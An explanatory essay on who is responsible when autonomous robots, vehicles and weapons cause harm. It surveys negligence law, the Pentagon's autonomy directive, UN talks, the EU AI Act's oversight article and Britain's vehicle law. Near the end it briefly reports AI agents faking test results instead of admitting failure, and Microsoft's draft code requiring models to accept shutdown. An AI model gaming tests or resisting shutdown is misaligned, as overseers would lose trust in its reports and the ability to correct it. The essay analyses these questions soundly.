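Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots that each make ten trips a day, and one trip in a million injures someone. The fleet makes 3.65 million trips a year, so the annual chance of at least one injury is about 97%. The managers can't predict where or when an injury will happen, but they know that one almost certainly will. They can be held responsible for running the fleet anyway, and for whether they did enough to reduce the risk.

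Courts have long reasoned similarly about negligence. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workers had left an open manhole in Edinburgh under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. While an eight-year-old boy was playing there, a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that the boy could claim damages because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

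Sparrow anticipated the reply that commanders accept a risk when they deploy a weapon, as with artillery shells that may go astray. He argues that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the choices. His argument seems right if nobody has told the commander how often the weapon makes mistakes, but less convincing if the commander knew the error rate and used the weapon near a village.

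There will still be harms for which nobody is to blame. A company may test its robots thoroughly and fix every fault it finds, and a robot may still injure somebody. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, not who is responsible. A driverless fleet might pass such a test if it injured far fewer people than human drivers would, even if nobody were to blame for its remaining crashes. We already accept that nobody is to blame when a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a van.

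### Paying without fault

The law can require compensation even when nobody has been shown to be at fault. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The victim has to show what caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

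The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When judges decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its sale. They can presume a defect if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. However, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Some victims of an unforeseeable fault may therefore receive no compensation.

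Liability without fault also gives companies a reason to look for dangers they haven't yet identified. If each injury in the fleet of 1,000 robots costs the company £200,000, it can expect to pay about £730,000 a year. A sensor that halves injuries would save it £365,000 a year, whether or not its engineers can explain the accidents.

Compensation doesn't fulfil every kind of responsibility, though. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate culpability from moral accountability, which involves explaining one's conduct to others; public accountability, which applies this to officials; and active responsibility, which means working to prevent harm beforehand. An insurer's payment provides none of these. A family may want to know why the robot was so close to the bakery door, but the insurer can pay without finding out.

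### Holding the organisation responsible

An organisation can be responsible for a failure even when no single employee is. Waymo's school bus fault came from two features that engineers might reasonably have approved separately. The company could still be at fault even if nobody knew about both, because it decides who reviews changes and whether anyone tests them together.

British law already holds organisations responsible for some deaths. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation commits a crime if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior managers' failings must be a substantial part of that breach. A court can impose an unlimited fine, but it can't imprison a company, and shareholders or customers may bear the cost. Corporate responsibility therefore works better alongside individual managers'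 responsibility than in place of it.

### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

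One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control. They made serious errors, but they had to take over suddenly with confusing information and had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged the employee in the driver's seat with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for neglecting her job. But the company had chosen to leave one person alone with a machine that needed constant watching, and only she faced criminal charges.

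Laws on human control are at particular risk of creating a crumple zone. A law that merely requires a person to approve a machine's decisions may leave that person to take the blame without enough time or information to prevent a mistake. It is therefore useful to ask separately whether a rule helps people foresee what a machine will do, gives them the power to intervene, or identifies someone who must answer for the result.

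### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. The directive kept almost unchanged the department's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A US government paper from 2018 described "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon.

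The directive is more specific about predictability. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and try to defeat it. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. The department thus wants to foresee the limits of the weapon's behavior, though not necessarily each choice within them. The directive does not set a number for "sufficient confidence", but the 3/*p* rule shows how much testing a strict threshold would require.

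Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review, which helps avoid relying on tests of an older version. Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against urgent or mass attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

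Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department must be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The directive's principles make defence personnel responsible for their use of AI, but don't specify which of them is responsible if a weapon passes every review and still mistakenly hits a bus.

### A revision under way

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The department had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post.

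Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks of hurriedly revising its autonomous weapons policy if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians.

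The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without approval. Keeping the power to intervene with the military makes sense for a commander who needs the system to work in battle, but it means a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the system off on its own.

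Anthropic had already tried to set such limits through its terms of use. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* recounts that the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defence but that today's leading AI systems weren't reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of these systems in an autonomous weapon.

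Elsewhere in the Pentagon, policy is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes revised targeting guidance, approved in April, that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would move from being in the loop to being on it. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both may be true, since the guidance concerns the future and the official was describing the present.

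Congress may also act. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force.

Any rule also depends on people carrying it out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, including weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once it was in use. The principles are guidance, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the office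 that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, which is too few to estimate how common these problems are.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit what other autonomous weapons can target and where and for how long they can be used.

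Predictability matters partly because the law of war forbids a commander to launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A commander who sends a weapon to look for radar vehicles can't weigh the civilian harm of a strike without knowing where it will happen. But the commander could confine the weapon to an area where a strike on any such vehicle would be lawful. The Red Cross's test concerns a weapon's effects, so a weapon could pass it even if nobody could predict which vehicle it would attack first.

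Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, according to IANS, the United States and Russia had several safeguards removed from a draft text. One required autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, which would have made foresight an explicit requirement. Another required people to review targets that AI had identified. They also had references to explainability and traceability removed, which would have helped investigators work out who was responsible for a mistake. The draft still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law.

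The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed instead to spend two years developing an instrument and will decide later whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The Red Cross considered it a missed opportunity, and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations the month before in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

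This gap between the vote and the result is largely due to the treaty's consensus rule, which lets a single country block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Willing states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as happened with landmines in 1997, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join.

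Existing law applies in the meantime. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon must distinguish combatants from civilians and take precautions to protect civilians. The talks haven't produced a specific rule about how predictable the weapon must be.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For civilian systems, the most detailed rule on human supervision is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its supervisors to:

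- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The companies and public bodies that use these systems have a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

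Article 14 mainly ensures that supervisors can intervene. It is better than a requirement for human approval alone because it also requires that supervisors have information and a way to stop the machine. But supervisors can miss failures even when they are aware of automation bias, and the article does not require anyone to predict the system's individual decisions. A bank's loan program could have a clear display and a stop button, and its supervisor might still approve every mistaken refusal.

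The original Act would have applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys a year later. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 doesn't cover many of the machines discussed here. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. EU lawmakers left the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle-safety legislation, so the article doesn't apply directly to a driverless taxi. An AI agent that handles complaints about parcels probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the article wouldn't cover it either.

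### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car and name an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, before the car can legally drive itself. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.

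The *user-in-charge* is a person who could take over the driving. While the car is driving itself, this person generally commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters unrelated to driving, such as insurance. If the car has no user-in-charge, as with a driverless taxi, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

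This largely prevents the user from becoming a moral crumple zone. However, a car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. The law therefore protects passengers who have been told they can stop watching, but someone whose job is to keep watching, like the Tempe operator, would have no immunity and would remain responsible.

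The Act also deals with foresight, mainly through its test for authorising cars. The government must publish safety principles intended to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than matching the average driver. A company that withholds or falsifies safety information can commit a criminal offence, with heavier penalties if this causes death or serious injury.

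After an incident, statutory inspectors can investigate and require people to provide evidence. Like the NTSB in the United States, they aim to reduce future risks rather than establish blame or liability, which may make engineers more willing to explain a fault. Separately, the regulator can still fine the company or suspend its authorisation.

The Act gives a clear answer about responsibility, but most of its system is not yet in force. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024. It still needs detailed regulations, and the government has aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 ministers said they would bring forward the permit scheme for passenger services, so that companies could run small taxi and bus pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026.

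### Promises to keep people in control

Companies and governments have also made commitments that no court can enforce. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's own AI models. The code puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown, and must let a task fail if the only alternative is to bypass the rules.

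The rule about failing is useful because it addresses the cheating that researchers have found in AI agents. If an agent can't repair a program honestly, its owner is better off with an admission of failure than with a faked test result. But Microsoft had not used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Writing a priority into a code also doesn't ensure a model will learn it. To check whether it has, testers would have to give the model tasks it can finish only by breaking a rule, preferably without the model recognising the test.

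On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Disclosure could improve foresight, since engineers in one country would learn from accidents in another. Burnham has indicated that such international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI.

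The effect of the final text depends largely on how it defines "control". Requiring a person to approve every action would rule out the driverless taxis that Britain is preparing to authorise. If someone only has to be able to switch the system off, an agent could comply while making 600 decisions an hour that nobody reads.
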